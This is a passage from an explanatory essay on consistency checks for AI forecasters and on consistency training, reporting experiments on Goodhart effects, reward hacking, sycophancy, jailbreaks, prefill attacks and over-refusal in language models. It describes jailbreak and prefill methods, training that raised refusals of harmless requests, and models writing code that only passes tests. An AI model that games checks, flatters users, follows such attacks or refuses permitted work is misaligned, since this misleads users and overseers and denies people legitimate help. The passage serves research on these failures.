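| P∧Q | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.333 |

The wrapper has pulled each forecast halfway towards 0.5 on the log-odds scale. If it treats negated questions the same way, the forecasts for each question and its negation now add up to exactly 1. But Cond requires the forecast for P∧Q to equal 0.449 × 0.5, which is about 0.225, and the wrapper returns 0.333. The violation score for Cond has risen from zero to about 0.015, above the 0.01 threshold at which a set fails.

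Nothing in the procedure prevents this. The Negation correction uses only one question and its negation at a time, but Cond requires one question's probability to equal the product of two others, and averaging each of the three probabilities separately with another number doesn't preserve that relationship.

The correction in this example would still look worthwhile judged by the total violation score. It removes the violations on the three Negation pairs, which were about 0.010, 0 and 0.105, and adds 0.015 on Cond. In the real Negation run, the increases outweighed the reductions, since the average violation over all ten checks rose by half.

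A similar mechanism might explain the And result. Suppose a model gives 0.2 to P and 0.8 to ¬P, which is consistent, but gives 0.1 to P∧Q and 0.5 to its negation. The wrapper leaves P at 0.2 and raises P∧Q to 0.25, which makes P and Q together more likely than P alone. Negating a compound question is harder than negating a simple one, because "not both" means that at least one of the events fails to happen. If GPT-4o-mini answered such questions badly, the wrapper would have used those bad answers to adjust forecasts that had been better. The averages fit this explanation but can't confirm it.

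### An earlier attempt with prompts

Fluri and colleagues had tried something similar in 2023, with instructions in place of arithmetic, as a simple stand-in for training.

Their first prompt targeted Negation. It told the model to start by writing down the opposite question and then answer both side by side, so that it would reason about the same pair whichever question a user asked. The second prompt targeted Paraphrasing and told the model to reduce the question to a standard wording and answer that. For each prompt, they measured Negation, Paraphrasing and Bayes' rule, but not Monotonicity, because its questions ask for quantities rather than probabilities. The table gives the share of strong violations alongside the original results.

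| Model and prompt | Negation | Paraphrasing | Bayes' rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo, original prompt | 52.6% | 30.8% | 68.6% |
| GPT-3.5-turbo, Negation prompt | 37.1% | 41.3% | 51.0% |
| GPT-3.5-turbo, Paraphrasing prompt | 44.0% | 37.5% | 45.1% |
| GPT-4, original prompt | 10.9% | 12.5% | 58.8% |
| GPT-4, Negation prompt | 2.9% | 17.3% | 68.6% |
| GPT-4, Paraphrasing prompt | 12.6% | 14.4% | 62.7% |

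The Negation prompt improved both models on Negation but made both worse on Paraphrasing. It also improved GPT-3.5-turbo on Bayes' rule but made GPT-4 worse. The Paraphrasing prompt failed even on its own check. The models didn't always arrive at the same standard wording, and Fluri and colleagues suspected that the instructions also confused them. They thought a better prompt likely existed.

These percentages rest on small samples. Under the Negation prompt, GPT-4 had five more strong violations on each of the two checks that got worse, out of 104 paraphrased questions and 51 sets for Bayes' rule. The evidence that it improved on Negation is stronger, since strong violations fell from 19 to 5 among 175 pairs. Fluri and colleagues described the result as "a small bit of evidence" that improving consistency on one check doesn't necessarily improve it on the others. The ArbitrageForecaster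 runs, which used a different model and method, also support this, although there the Negation correction reduced Paraphrase violations and made consistency worse on other checks.

### From patching to training

Neither experiment trained a model. One changed the prompt, and the other used ArbitrageForecaster to adjust the model's output. Training by gradient descent, which adjusts the weights in small steps, could work better than patching because the same weights produce the answers to all questions, so a change that improves how the model handles negation might also help with compound questions. It could also work worse, because training can find shortcuts such as the simple Negation rule described earlier, whereas ArbitrageForecaster only follows a fixed formula.

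Paleka and colleagues were therefore extrapolating when they warned that a learning model could "Goodhart" consistency. Their runs show that violations on a chosen check can fall sharply while accuracy gets worse, but not how often training would produce that outcome. One way to find out would be a training loop they mention as a possibility, similar to that of AlphaZero, the game-playing program that learned to imitate the results of its own search. A developer would train the model on the wrapper's corrected forecasts, wrap the improved model again, and repeat. The choice of checks would matter a great deal, given the Negation and combined runs, because the model would learn whatever errors the wrapper introduced.

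The choice of model also limits the results. GPT-4o-mini was a small model even in 2024, and it failed 88% of Cond sets before any correction, so a wrapper that combines many of its answers is combining many flawed ones. Stronger models might give the wrapper better answers to combine, but would also leave it fewer errors to correct.

In 2026, FutureSearch's *The best forecasters agree with themselves* described a more successful repair of stronger systems. FutureSearch, a company that builds forecasting agents, says that the best agents now rarely fail simple logical checks, although Andrews and Sarkar still found measurable incoherence that year. The company looks for forecasts that are logically possible but absurd together. If an agent gives an 8% chance that Russia will invade a European country other than Ukraine, and a 7% chance that it will invade Austria, the pair passes the Consequence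 check. But it implies that if Russia invaded any such country, it would almost certainly invade Austria. A language model reviews groups of related forecasts for such problems and decides which numbers to change.

On 1,430 resolved questions, this review improved the Brier scores of all nine agents that FutureSearch tested. Four of the improvements were statistically significant, ranging from 0.0017 to 0.0031, and the other five were too small to distinguish from zero. FutureSearch was testing its own product, but the comparison suggests that correcting inconsistent forecasts need not reduce accuracy. In the Austria example, the reviewer would raise the 8% a little and lower the 7% a lot, because it has some information about Austria. ArbitrageForecaster has no such information, and when two answers conflict it moves towards the worse one as readily as the better one.

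## Why can a model pass the checks and still be wrong?

A model can pass every check on a list and still be incoherent, because the list covers only some of the ways forecasts can conflict. Better checks can make passing a more reliable sign of coherence. But even a perfectly coherent model can be wrong about the world, no matter how many consistency checks a developer adds.

### Passing the list without being coherent

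A forecaster that answers 0.5 to every question passes seven of the ten checks with no knowledge. The table shows how badly it fails the other three.

| Check | With 0.5 for every question | Violation score |
|---|---|---|
| Negation | 0.5 + 0.5 = 1 | 0 |
| Paraphrase | 0.5 = 0.5 | 0 |
| Consequence | 0.5 ≤ 0.5 | 0 |
| AndOr | 0.5 + 0.5 = 0.5 + 0.5 | 0 |
| And | 0 ≤ 0.5 ≤ 0.5 | 0 |
| Or | 0.5 ≤ 0.5 ≤ 1 | 0 |
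| ExpEvidence | 0.5 = 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 | 0 |
| Cond | 0.5 × 0.5 is 0.25, not 0.5 | 0.069 |
| But | 0.5 + 0.5 is 1, not 0.5 | 0.170 |
| CondCond | 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 is 0.125, not 0.5 | 0.185 |

The scores follow from the arbitrage metric. For the But check, the bettor earns log(32/27), or about 0.170, in every permitted outcome by lowering the prices of P and ¬P∧Q to 1/3 each and raising the price of P∨Q to 2/3.

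A forecaster that ignores the question has an average violation of 0.042 over all ten checks. Paleka and colleagues measured an average of 0.06 for o1-mini, one of the best reasoning models of 2024, so ranking forecasters by this average would place the one that ignores the question above o1-mini.

A slightly cleverer trick passes all ten checks, including But, Cond and CondCond. The forecaster looks only at a question's logical form. It gives 0.5 to every simple question and treats simple questions as independent, so it gives 0.25 to P∧Q and to ¬P∧Q, 0.75 to P∨Q, 0.125 to P∧Q∧T, and 0.5 to a simple question with a condition attached. Its forecasts on the simple questions are still worthless, because every one of them is 0.5.

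A model could plausibly learn this trick, because the compound questions are often easy to recognize. The And question about AI laws in the US and Canada begins "Will both of the following occur", followed by parts (a) and (b), and the instructions for writing Or questions suggest a similar phrase. Paleka and colleagues tried to make compound questions read naturally, though, because they worried that an artificial format would change how models answer.

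The coin-tossing forecaster is incoherent because it gives each candidate in a three-way election a 0.5 chance of winning, for a total of 1.5. A developer could catch this by adding a check on mutually exclusive outcomes, but the check has to include enough questions. Suppose a forecaster gives each of eleven candidates a 0.1 chance of winning, and no chance that any two of them both win. Any ten of those forecasts add up to 1 and fit a distribution in which the eleventh candidate can't win, so they pass every valid check on those ten candidates. Only a check that covers all eleven reveals the total of 1.1.

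By de Finetti's theorem, a Dutch book exists for any incoherent list of forecasts, and the questions in that Dutch book make up a check that the forecaster fails. So as long as the model is incoherent, there is always a failed check for an adversary to find, though finding it may be hard.

### Did the Negation run drift towards 50%?

But Cond and CondCond, which the constant forecaster fails, are also the checks whose scores rose most when ArbitrageForecaster optimized Negation. One possible explanation is that GPT-4o-mini gave vaguer answers to negated questions, and averaging them in pulled its forecasts towards 0.5. Paleka and colleagues mention the constant forecaster only as an example of overfitting, not as an explanation of this run.

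The worsening Brier score fits the hypothesis, since it moved towards the 0.25 of random guessing. Other results fit less well. The violation on the Cond check ended at 0.131, nearly twice the constant forecaster's score, so a complete drift to 0.5 would have left it far lower. The And and AndOr checks also got worse, although the constant forecaster passes both. The But, Cond and CondCond checks already had the highest violations before the run began, and the violation on And rose much more in relative terms, about sixfold.

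A pull that is strong on some questions and weak on others would explain these numbers better than a uniform one. Checking this would require looking at how the individual forecasts moved, which the published averages don't show.

### Coherent forecasts of a false world

Any probability distribution passes every valid check. A distribution gives each possible outcome a weight, and the weights add up to 1. The forecast for a question is the total weight of the outcomes in which the event happens. Every outcome falls under either P or ¬P, so the Negation pair adds up to 1. The forecast for Q∣P is F(P∧Q) divided by F(P), so multiplying it by F(P) gives F(P∧Q), as Cond requires. Distributions also pass any valid check added later. If a distribution failed a check, a forecaster who held that distribution would fail it even in a world where the distribution was exactly right, so the check would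 be invalid.

This argument holds even if the forecaster puts its weight on the wrong outcomes. Before the 2024 election, a forecaster that put all its weight on a world in which Kamala Harris won would have given 0 to "Will Trump be elected US president?" and 1 to "Will someone other than Trump be elected US president?" These forecasts pass Negation perfectly, but because Trump won, their Brier score is 1, the worst possible. The model that answered 0.5 and 0.7 to the same questions fails Negation but has a better Brier score, 0.37.

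A consistency check can show that a particular forecast is wrong if it includes a question whose answer is already known. If P implies Q and Q has turned out false, any forecast for P above zero is an error. But this relies on the known answer, and questions about 2028 don't have known answers yet.

An adversary is under the same restriction, so it could write checks about Harris's presidency for years without finding a violation. Training on the violation score V pushes a model neither towards a false world like this one nor away from it.

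### What the accuracy theorem guarantees

This may seem to conflict with the theorem that making forecasts coherent improves their accuracy. The theorem belongs to a separate tradition from Dutch book arguments. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Utility Arguments for Epistemic Norms* explains that arguments in this tradition judge beliefs by purely epistemic standards such as accuracy, not by the practical results of acting on them. De Finetti proved a version of the theorem for squared error, and in 1998 the philosopher James Joyce proved that it holds for every measure of inaccuracy that meets certain conditions. The encyclopedia's *Supplement to Epistemic Utility Arguments for Epistemic Norms* calls Joyce's result the original dominance argument for obeying the laws of probability.

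Predd and colleagues illustrate the theorem with two events, E and F, where E can't happen without F. Forecasts of 0.95 for E and 0.55 for F are incoherent because E can't be more likely than F. The table compares their total squared error with that of the coherent forecasts 0.6 for E and 0.9 for F.

| What happens | Incoherent: 0.95 and 0.55 | Coherent: 0.6 and 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| E and F | 0.205 | 0.170 |
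| F only | 1.105 | 0.370 |
| Neither | 1.205 | 1.170 |

The coherent pair has the smaller error in every row. For squared error, the reason is geometric. The coherent forecasts form a region without dents, whose corners are the possible outcomes. A line from an incoherent forecast to the nearest coherent one makes an angle of at least 90 degrees there with the direction of any corner. So every corner, including the true outcome, is closer to that coherent forecast than to the incoherent one. Predd and colleagues extend this argument to other proper scoring rules by replacing ordinary distance with a more general measure.

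The theorem guarantees only that some coherent set of forecasts does better than the incoherent pair. Many other coherent sets do worse. For example, the confident forecasts of a Harris victory were coherent but much less accurate than the incoherent pair. Predd and colleagues also prove that no coherent set can do at least as well as a different coherent set in every outcome, so the theorem can't be used to choose between two coherent forecasters who disagree.

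Because the guarantee covers only the total error, it doesn't protect a user of ArbitrageForecaster, who receives the corrected forecast for a single question.

Suppose a model gives x a probability of 0.8 and ¬x a probability of 0.6. The second answer implies 0.4 for x, and the wrapper corrects the forecast for x to about 0.62. Each forecast's score is the logarithm of the probability it gave to what happened, and scores closer to zero are better. If x happens, the corrected forecast scores −0.48. The two original answers score −0.22 and −0.92, or −0.57 on average, so the correction beats their average, as the theorem requires. But without the correction, the user who asked about x would have received 0.8, which scores better, at −0.22.

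If x doesn't happen, the correction improves the user's score from −1.61 to −0.97. But if x happens more than about 72% of the time when the model gives this pair of answers, the correction makes the user's forecast worse on average. This would happen with a model that judges plain questions well, so that x happens 80% of the time, but answers negated ones poorly.

A developer could try to fix this by giving the user's question more weight. Predd and colleagues note that the theorem still holds when each question has its own scoring rule, so the developer could count an error on x a thousand times as heavily as an error on ¬x. The correction would then make the forecasts coherent by changing almost only the forecast for ¬x, and the user would still get an answer of almost exactly 0.8 for x.

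### Which kind of Goodhart's law is this?

*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four ways optimization can break the relationship between a measure and a goal.

Regressional Goodhart comes from noise. If a measure equals the goal plus random error, selecting for a high measure also selects for errors that happen to raise it. This affects anyone who picks the most consistent of several existing models. Given the correlation of 0.62 between consistency and accuracy on market questions, and assuming both follow a normal distribution, a model two standard deviations more consistent than average would still be a sensible choice, but we should expect it to be only about 1.2 standard deviations more accurate than average.

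Extremal Goodhart occurs when optimization pushes a measure into a range where its old relationship to the goal fails. Manheim and Garrabrant give the example of instruments that read too low once the wind exceeds their design limits. The 2024 correlations could fail in the same way once training brings violations near zero, which the coin-tossing forecaster achieves without knowing anything. *Embedded Agency* (2019) relates this to the difference between interpolation and extrapolation, and says the change often comes with little or no warning.

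In causal Goodhart, the person using the measure acts on the system and changes how the measure relates to the goal. In the form Manheim and Garrabrant call metric manipulation, the person changes the measure directly, like a teacher who changes students' grades without improving their learning. A rule that answers every negated question with 1 minus the original forecast is a clear case of metric manipulation. ArbitrageForecaster is a more complicated case because it also changes the forecasts users receive and can make those forecasts better or worse.

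Adversarial Goodhart involves another agent with its own goals. Manheim and Garrabrant include the "cobra effect" here, named after a story in which British officials in colonial India paid for dead cobras and people began breeding cobras for the reward. A model that learns a shortcut because training rewards low violations resembles the breeders, though it is debatable whether it has goals of its own. A clearer example would be a model that recognized consistency checks and answered them differently from ordinary questions. The ArbitrageForecaster runs provide no evidence of this, since they involved no training.

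These categories describe how a measure fails, but not how bad the result is. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, call the law weak when optimizing the measure too far is useless for the goal, and strong when it is harmful. They prove that the outcome depends on the probability of very large discrepancies between the measure and the goal. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) continues this theoretical work. The simple Negation rule would be a weak case, because it leaves the original forecasts unchanged. The Negation run looks more like a strong case, because accuracy fell.

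### An earlier case: reward models

OpenAI researchers had already measured Goodhart's law in language models with a different kind of target, the score from a reward model (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022, *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*). A reward model learns from human comparisons to predict which of two answers a person would prefer, and developers use that prediction as a score for training chatbots.

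Gao and colleagues used a large reward model, with 6 billion parameters, in place of human judges, because collecting enough human judgements to track the true goal throughout training would have been expensive. They trained smaller reward models on this "gold" model's comparisons between pairs of answers. They then optimized language models of the GPT-3 family against the smaller reward models and tracked the gold score.

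As optimization continued, the gold score rose, reached a peak and then fell, even while the score from the smaller reward model went on rising. Let d be the square root of the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the optimized model and the original, which measures how far optimization has moved the model. With best-of-n sampling, in which the model writes n answers and the reward model picks one, the gold score followed

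R(d) = d(α − βd)

and with reinforcement learning it followed

R(d) = d(α − β log d).

α and β are constants that depend on the reward model, and R starts at zero. Under the best-of-n formula, the gold score peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to zero at twice that distance. Under the reinforcement learning formula, it peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1) and returns to zero at about 2.7 times the peak distance. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data with n up to 1,000, and it then predicted results with n up to 60,000.

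Larger reward models and more comparisons led to better gold scores. A larger language model did not make the problem noticeably worse, although only two sizes were tested.

Under simple assumptions about the noise, regressional Goodhart can slow the rise of the gold score but can't reverse it. Gao and colleagues therefore blame the decline mainly on extremal Goodhart. For example, a reward model might learn that longer answers are better, which may be true of the answers in its training data but not of very long ones. They consider their models too weak for adversarial Goodhart, and warn that the curves might not hold for more capable models.

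The forecasting experiments do not show the same curve. Accuracy in the Negation run fell in the first round, so there was no early gain to preserve by stopping sooner. Accuracy in the Paraphrase run improved and then levelled off. Each run lasted only four rounds, so we can infer little from either about the effects of longer optimization.

In some ways a check set is a safer target than a reward model. The rule that F(P) and F(¬P) add up to 1 holds for every question, however unfamiliar, although the language model that writes the questions can make mistakes. If the questions are written correctly, a large violation always means that some forecast is wrong, whereas a reward model can give a good answer a low score. V also can't go below zero, so once a model passes every check on the list, training on V no longer changes it.

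But human comparisons contain information about the goal, and consistency checks don't. A developer whose reward model has started to fail can collect new comparisons and train a new one. Gao and colleagues calculated that, with reinforcement learning, dividing the optimization into k rounds with a fresh reward model for each would add βd log k to the final gold score if α and β stayed the same. A developer can also replace consistency checks after every round, and the new ones may expose conflicts that the old ones missed. But the new checks still contain no information about what will happen, so a model that is coherent and wrong would pass them as easily as the old ones.

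## What does consistency training do to a model's other behaviour?

ArbitrageForecaster corrected answers that a model had already given. Consistency training instead changes the model's weights so that its answers to related inputs agree, usually without labelled answers. This can also change its answers to questions not used in training. Experiments with consistency training from 2025 and 2026 deal mostly with chatbots, not forecasters. Many train the model to give the same answer to prompts that differ only in something irrelevant, a relation close to the Paraphrase check.

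### Which answer moves?

Africa and Mani (2026), in *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, write the general objective as

L = E over x, τ₁, τ₂ of [ d( f(x, τ₁), f(x, τ₂) ) ]

Here x is a prompt, τ₁ and τ₂ are two ways of presenting it or of sampling an answer, f is the output or internal state being compared, and d is a distance. Training lowers the average disagreement. (The conference's website lists the paper as *Consistency Training Is Not Neutral to Alignment*.)

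The formula doesn't determine which of two conflicting answers should change. Suppose a forecaster gives 0.7 to a question and 0.5 to its negation. Training could lower the second forecast to 0.3 or the first to 0.5. Either change removes the violation, but the two give the user different forecasts. In practice the developer takes one answer as the target and trains the model towards it, so the result depends heavily on where that target comes from. Africa and Mani compare seven methods.

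| Method | Source of the target |
|---|---|
| Self-confidence | Of three sampled answers, the one to which the model gives the highest average log-probability per token |
| Diverse decoding | Of three answers generated by different procedures, the one that a separate ranking model prefers |
| Multi-view consistency | The model's ordinary answer, kept only if it agrees with the model's answer in another format |
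| Self-refinement | The model's own revision of its draft |
| Self-rewarding | The model's answer, with the model's own score for it placed in front |
| Output-level training | The model's answer to the same prompt without a misleading cue |
| Activation-level training | The model's internal activations on the same prompt without the cue |

None of these methods needs a person to supply correct answers, but two use an outside model. Diverse decoding uses the ranking model, and the method that compares answers in different formats uses GPT-4o-mini to check whether they agree.

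### Teaching a model to ignore flattery and jailbreaks

*Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks* (Irpan, Turner and colleagues, 2025) applies the last two methods in the table to sycophancy and jailbreaks. Sycophancy is a model's tendency to go along with the user's opinion even when it is wrong. A jailbreak wraps a harmful request in other text, such as a role-playing scenario, so that a model complies with something it would otherwise refuse. The model often responds well to the bare request, without the user's opinion or the added text, and the developer can use that response as the training target.

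The output-level method, which James Chua and co-authors had introduced in 2024, takes four steps. Irpan and colleagues illustrate them with a sum:

1. Take a clean prompt, "What is 2+2?"
2. Record the model's answer, "4".
3. Add a misleading cue: "A math expert usually answers 5."
4. Fine-tune the model to give the recorded answer to the prompt with the cue.

The researchers developed the activation-level method themselves. It trains the model to produce the same activations, the numbers passed from layer to layer, with the cue as without it. The loss is the squared distance between the two sets of activations, averaged over all layers and over the words shared at the end of both prompts. An earlier test on Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model, suggested this might work. When the researchers copied activations from a run without the cue into a run with it, the model resisted the user's wrong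 suggestion 86% of the time, up from 49%.

They compared both methods with two alternatives. One is direct preference optimization, which trains the model towards its clean answer and away from the answer it gave with the cue. The other is ordinary fine-tuning on an older model's answers. The table gives the results in percent for Gemini 2.5 Flash, the largest model they trained. The two sycophancy columns and the four jailbreak columns come from separate training runs.

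| Training | Resisted the user's wrong answer | Accuracy on MMLU | ClearHarm jailbreaks that worked | WildguardTest jailbreaks that worked | Harmless XSTest prompts answered | Harmless WildJailbreak prompts answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 86.0 | 90.3 | 67.8 | 47.2 | 89.5 | 98.1 |
| Output-level | 89.2 | 89.1 | 2.9 | 8.4 | 77.9 | 73.1 |
| Activation-level | 86.7 | 87.8 | 52.2 | 24.0 | 81.4 | 95.2 |
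| Preference optimization | 73.0 | 89.6 | 3.5 | 8.1 | 83.7 | 63.8 |
| Older model's answers | 81.4 | 66.4 | 11.2 | 13.9 | 82.6 | 87.5 |

Gemini showed little sycophancy before training, so training could reduce it only slightly. On four smaller Gemma models, output-level training raised the rate of resisting wrong suggestions by 10 to 13 percentage points, and activation-level training raised it by 11 to 15. MMLU accuracy changed little for most of these models.

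Output-level training nearly stopped the ClearHarm jailbreaks, but it also made the model too cautious. The share of harmless WildJailbreak prompts it answered fell from 98% to 73%. That benchmark has only 105 prompts, and all of them were written to look harmful, so ordinary users would be wrongly refused less often. Irpan and colleagues expect that mixing in examples of harmless requests would help, though they didn't add any in these runs.

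The models learned to ignore sycophancy cues on new questions, since the training questions came from three datasets and the test questions from a fourth, MMLU. However, the cue was of the same kind in training and testing, a user suggesting a wrong answer. The jailbreak tests mixed kinds of jailbreak that the models had trained on with kinds they had not, and the published figures don't separate the two, so they don't show how much the models improved on new kinds.

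Somewhat unexpectedly, output-level and activation-level training each improved only its own measure of consistency on the same pairs of prompts, although both made Gemma 3 4B about equally resistant to sycophancy. Output-level training pushed the activations for clean and cued prompts further apart, and activation-level training hardly reduced the output-level loss. A developer who looked only at the measure not used in training would have wrongly concluded that the training had failed. So a held-out measure is informative only if it tracks something the developer wants.

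For the jailbreak training, Irpan and colleagues kept only requests that the model refused in clean form and answered in wrapped form. They had therefore decided beforehand that refusing was right, so the training wasn't really label-free. They say that if a model doesn't behave well on clean prompts, the same training could make it consistently unsafe.

### Training models that already misbehave

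Africa and Mani tested what happens when the model's own answers are bad. They first fine-tuned open models with 7 to 70 billion parameters to misbehave in known ways, which gave them 108 "model organisms", and then applied the seven methods. They used four kinds of failure:

- Reward hacking included writing code that only handles the test cases.
- Emergent misalignment is broad bad behaviour that appears after training on a narrow set of bad examples, such as risky financial advice.
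- Spurious correlations are accidental patterns that a model relies on, such as a link between the word "ambiance" and a restaurant's rating.
- For sycophancy, the models learned from conversations in which a user proposed the correct greatest common divisor of two numbers and the model confirmed it. Afterwards they also confirmed wrong ones.

The effects varied so much across more than 600 runs that Africa and Mani rely mainly on how often each failure decreased. The last two columns give the average change in failure rate for the two methods Irpan and colleagues had used.

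| Failure | Runs in which it decreased, all methods | Output-level training, change in points | Activation-level training, change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | 63% | −48.5 | −55.2 |
| Emergent misalignment | 72% | −17.5 | −17.2 |
| Spurious correlations | 50% | −13.2 | +9.5 |
| Sycophancy | 25% | +10.0 | +18.8 |

The other five methods mostly had smaller effects. Self-refinement, for instance, lowered emergent misalignment by 5.3 points and raised sycophancy by 7.8.

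Two methods that reduced sycophancy for Irpan and colleagues increased it in the model organisms. Africa and Mani attribute the difference to the training target, which is the model's own answers to clean prompts. Irpan and colleagues started with normally trained models, whose answers to clean prompts were usually not sycophantic. The model organisms often gave sycophantic answers even to clean prompts, so the training taught them to do the same everywhere.

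For the methods that write new training answers, Africa and Mani examined whether choosing among candidates caused the changes. Let η(s) be the probability that an answer with score s shows the bad behaviour. If η rises with the score, picking the highest-scoring of k candidates makes the bad behaviour more common, and a larger k makes it worse. If η falls, picking makes the behaviour less common, and if η is flat, picking has no effect. In most cases η was nearly flat, varying by less than 10 percentage points. In a test on reward hacking, training on a single candidate worked about as well as training on the best of several.

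They conclude that the main cause is a general shift in the training answers. These answers differ in style and content from what the model would usually write, and fine-tuning on them changes its behaviour whichever candidate is chosen. As a control, they trained each model on its own most likely answers, without scoring or comparing them. Reward hacking still fell by 7.1 points and emergent misalignment by 0.8. Sycophancy fell by only 0.7 points, so they infer that scoring and refining are what increase it.

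The explanation is weaker for sycophancy. Output-level and activation-level training don't choose among candidates, yet they raised sycophancy more than self-refinement did, probably because their targets were bad. Africa and Mani also found the same pattern of less reward hacking, less emergent misalignment and more sycophancy when they picked training answers with an ordinary reward model instead of a consistency method. Perhaps any score that favours agreeable answers would raise sycophancy, in which case the rise has little to do with consistency.

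They also suggest that sycophancy survives consistency training because it is stable. Sycophantic answers followed one template of validation and praise, while reward hacking took many forms. When an 8-billion and a 70-billion-parameter model wrote training answers for the same prompts, their answers differed about ten times as much on reward hacking as on sycophancy. This evidence is indirect because it compares two models rather than one model's answers under different cues.

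The direction of the effect also depended on the starting model. Consistency training raised sycophancy by an average of 19.8 points in the base versions of Llama 3.1, but lowered it by 0.2 points in the versions that Meta had already trained to follow instructions. In the 70-billion-parameter models, emergent misalignment disappeared but reward hacking increased, though each setting was run only once.

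The training didn't target responses to harmful requests, but the average score for complying with them on the StrongREJECT benchmark rose from 0.003 to 0.113, and the score rose in 489 of 494 runs. Other kinds of fine-tuning might weaken a model's refusals too, so consistency may not be the cause. But a developer who checked only whether the answers agreed would have missed this increase.

### Should the rule change, or the behaviour?

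Pres, Ruis and colleagues (2026), in *Self-CTRL*, let the developer choose which side moves. The relation they train links what a model says it does to what it does. In their example, a Llama model with 8 billion parameters states that it won't respond to requests that invoke discrimination, and then agrees to argue that people should ignore non-western thinkers. Training can change the stated rule to fit the behaviour, change the behaviour to fit the rule, or do both:

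L = λ · L(behaviour) + (1 − λ) · L(rule)

The method uses reinforcement learning, and the reward is higher when the rule predicts the behaviour better. Training changes only the rule when λ = 0 and only the behaviour when λ = 1.

The first test used 100 imaginary biased coins, each with its own name. A model learned to imitate flips of all 100, but learned to state the probability of heads for only 50 of them. Consistency training on 40 of the other 50 then rewarded stated probabilities that matched the model's own simulated flips. On the 10 coins left out of this training, the fit between stated and simulated probabilities (R², where 1 is perfect) rose from 0.24 to 0.64. A comparison model that had learned the true probabilities of the 40 coins reached 0.62.

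The stated probabilities also became more accurate, with an R² of 0.63 against the true ones, because the model had learned its flips from real data and the answer it used as a target already reflected the true probabilities. A forecaster whose conflicting answers are both guesses has no such target.

In the second test, the model described how it handled certain kinds of request, and a jury of language models judged whether its responses followed the description. The jurors worked from conflicting ethical theories, because such jurors should disagree about whether a response follows a rule only when the rule is vague. Training used 756 requests from eight of ten categories. The jury's scores also improved on the two categories left out, hate speech and vulnerable audiences. But the jury's score was also the training reward, so this result doesn't show whether the model would improve on a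 different measure.

Pres and colleagues therefore brought in an outsider, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, which predicted whether the model would refuse each of 400 borderline requests. They compared its accuracy with and without the stated rule:

gain = (accuracy with the rule − accuracy without it) / (1 − accuracy without it)

Before training, the gain was −0.09, so the rules were slightly misleading. Changing only the rules raised it to 0.81. Changing only the behaviour lowered it to −0.29, even though the jury had found the behaviour more consistent with the rules. The measure that training optimized rose while an independent measure of the same relation fell, much as Goodhart's law would predict. The independent measure also has a weakness, because training changed how easily Gemini could guess without the rule.

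Behaviour training did better on another test, in which Gemini read the rule and wrote requests that the model should refuse if the rule was accurate. The untrained model refused 36% of them, compared with 62% after behaviour training and 92% after rule training. A comparison model, whose judge had scored its responses without seeing any stated rule, did slightly better than the behaviour-trained one. Much of the improvement from behaviour training may therefore have come from the judge's own standard for a good response.

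Behaviour training cut the share of successful attacks on the HarmBench benchmark from 15% to 0.5%, but it also raised refusals of harmless everyday requests from 1% to 10%.

Without safeguards, models often drifted towards saying that they followed the principle "be safe" in every situation, a rule that almost any response satisfies. A model could also get a perfect score by saying that it refuses everything and then doing so. Pres and colleagues prevented these outcomes with structured questions, a penalty for needless refusals and some ordinary instruction training. They had a related problem with Qwen3-8B, which refused so few requests that the training could not distinguish a precise rule about refusals from a vague one.

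### Does training on one cue help with another?

Most experiments so far train and test a model on the same relation. *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack* (Gautam, Shah and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to a held-out check, because it trained Gemma 3 27B on one kind of pressure and measured the model's behaviour under three others.

This comparison covered sycophancy, jailbreaks and two of the other problems in the study. In the frustration test, a user rejects every answer for up to 20 turns, and the model's replies begin to resemble distress. In a prefill attack, the attacker writes the opening words of the model's reply, such as "Yes, absolutely", and the model continues from there. Lower numbers are better throughout the table.

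| Trained on | Sycophancy, relative to the untrained model | Share of jailbreaks that worked | Frustration, from 0 to 10 | Extra compliance caused by prefills |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1.00 | 0.49 | 4.50 | 0.52 |
| Sycophancy | 0.04 | 0.47 | 5.91 | 0.34 |
| Jailbreaks | 0.42 | 0.51 | 0.81 | 0.34 |
| Frustration | 0.94 | 0.87 | 0.54 | 0.40 |

Nine of these results concern a kind of pressure the model wasn't trained on. Five are clearly better than the untrained model's, two are nearly the same and two are worse. The most worrying is in the last row, where training against frustration raised the share of successful jailbreaks from 49% to 87%. Gautam and colleagues think the model learned to stay calm and keep engaging, which is right when a user keeps rejecting its answers but wrong when the user wants instructions for a weapon. They think training transfers when the new situation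 needs the same correction as the training situation, and backfires when it needs the opposite one.

That explanation fits, but they arrived at it after seeing the results. The jailbreak row is also odd, because jailbreak training did nothing for jailbreaks in this model yet sharply reduced sycophancy and frustration, so whatever transferred was not resistance to jailbreaks. The prefill column subtracts how often the model complies without a prefill, so a model that became more willing to comply in general could score better on it. These results all come from one model and three training runs, which Gautam and colleagues selected as strong against the problem each one targeted.

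Another of their experiments shows how narrow the learned relation can be. A list of harmless biographical facts about Hitler can lead a model to speak as Hitler and take on his views. Gautam and colleagues applied output-level training with facts about Hitler only, and the model then stopped adopting any of the 44 characters they tried, including 43 that the training had not covered. But those facts came before the question, and none of their training methods stopped the attack when the same facts came after the question.

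### Could broad training generalize?

If training on one relation transfers unreliably, training on many at once might do better. Pres, Li and colleagues (2026) argue for this in *Position*, but report no experiments of their own. They describe consistency with the same two relations as the forecasting checks, R between the questions and S between the answers. A model scores 0 if S holds whenever R does, and −1 otherwise. Under this definition, sycophancy, sensitivity to wording, factual contradictions and false self-descriptions all count as the same general kind of violation, which developers could reduce with one set of tools.

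Their main hope rests on a comparison with instruction tuning, where a model trained on many tasks written as instructions also follows instructions for tasks it wasn't trained on. They write that consistency training "may encourage models to more broadly respect consistency relations" beyond the ones it uses. Paleka and colleagues had a similar hope for a varied list of checks.

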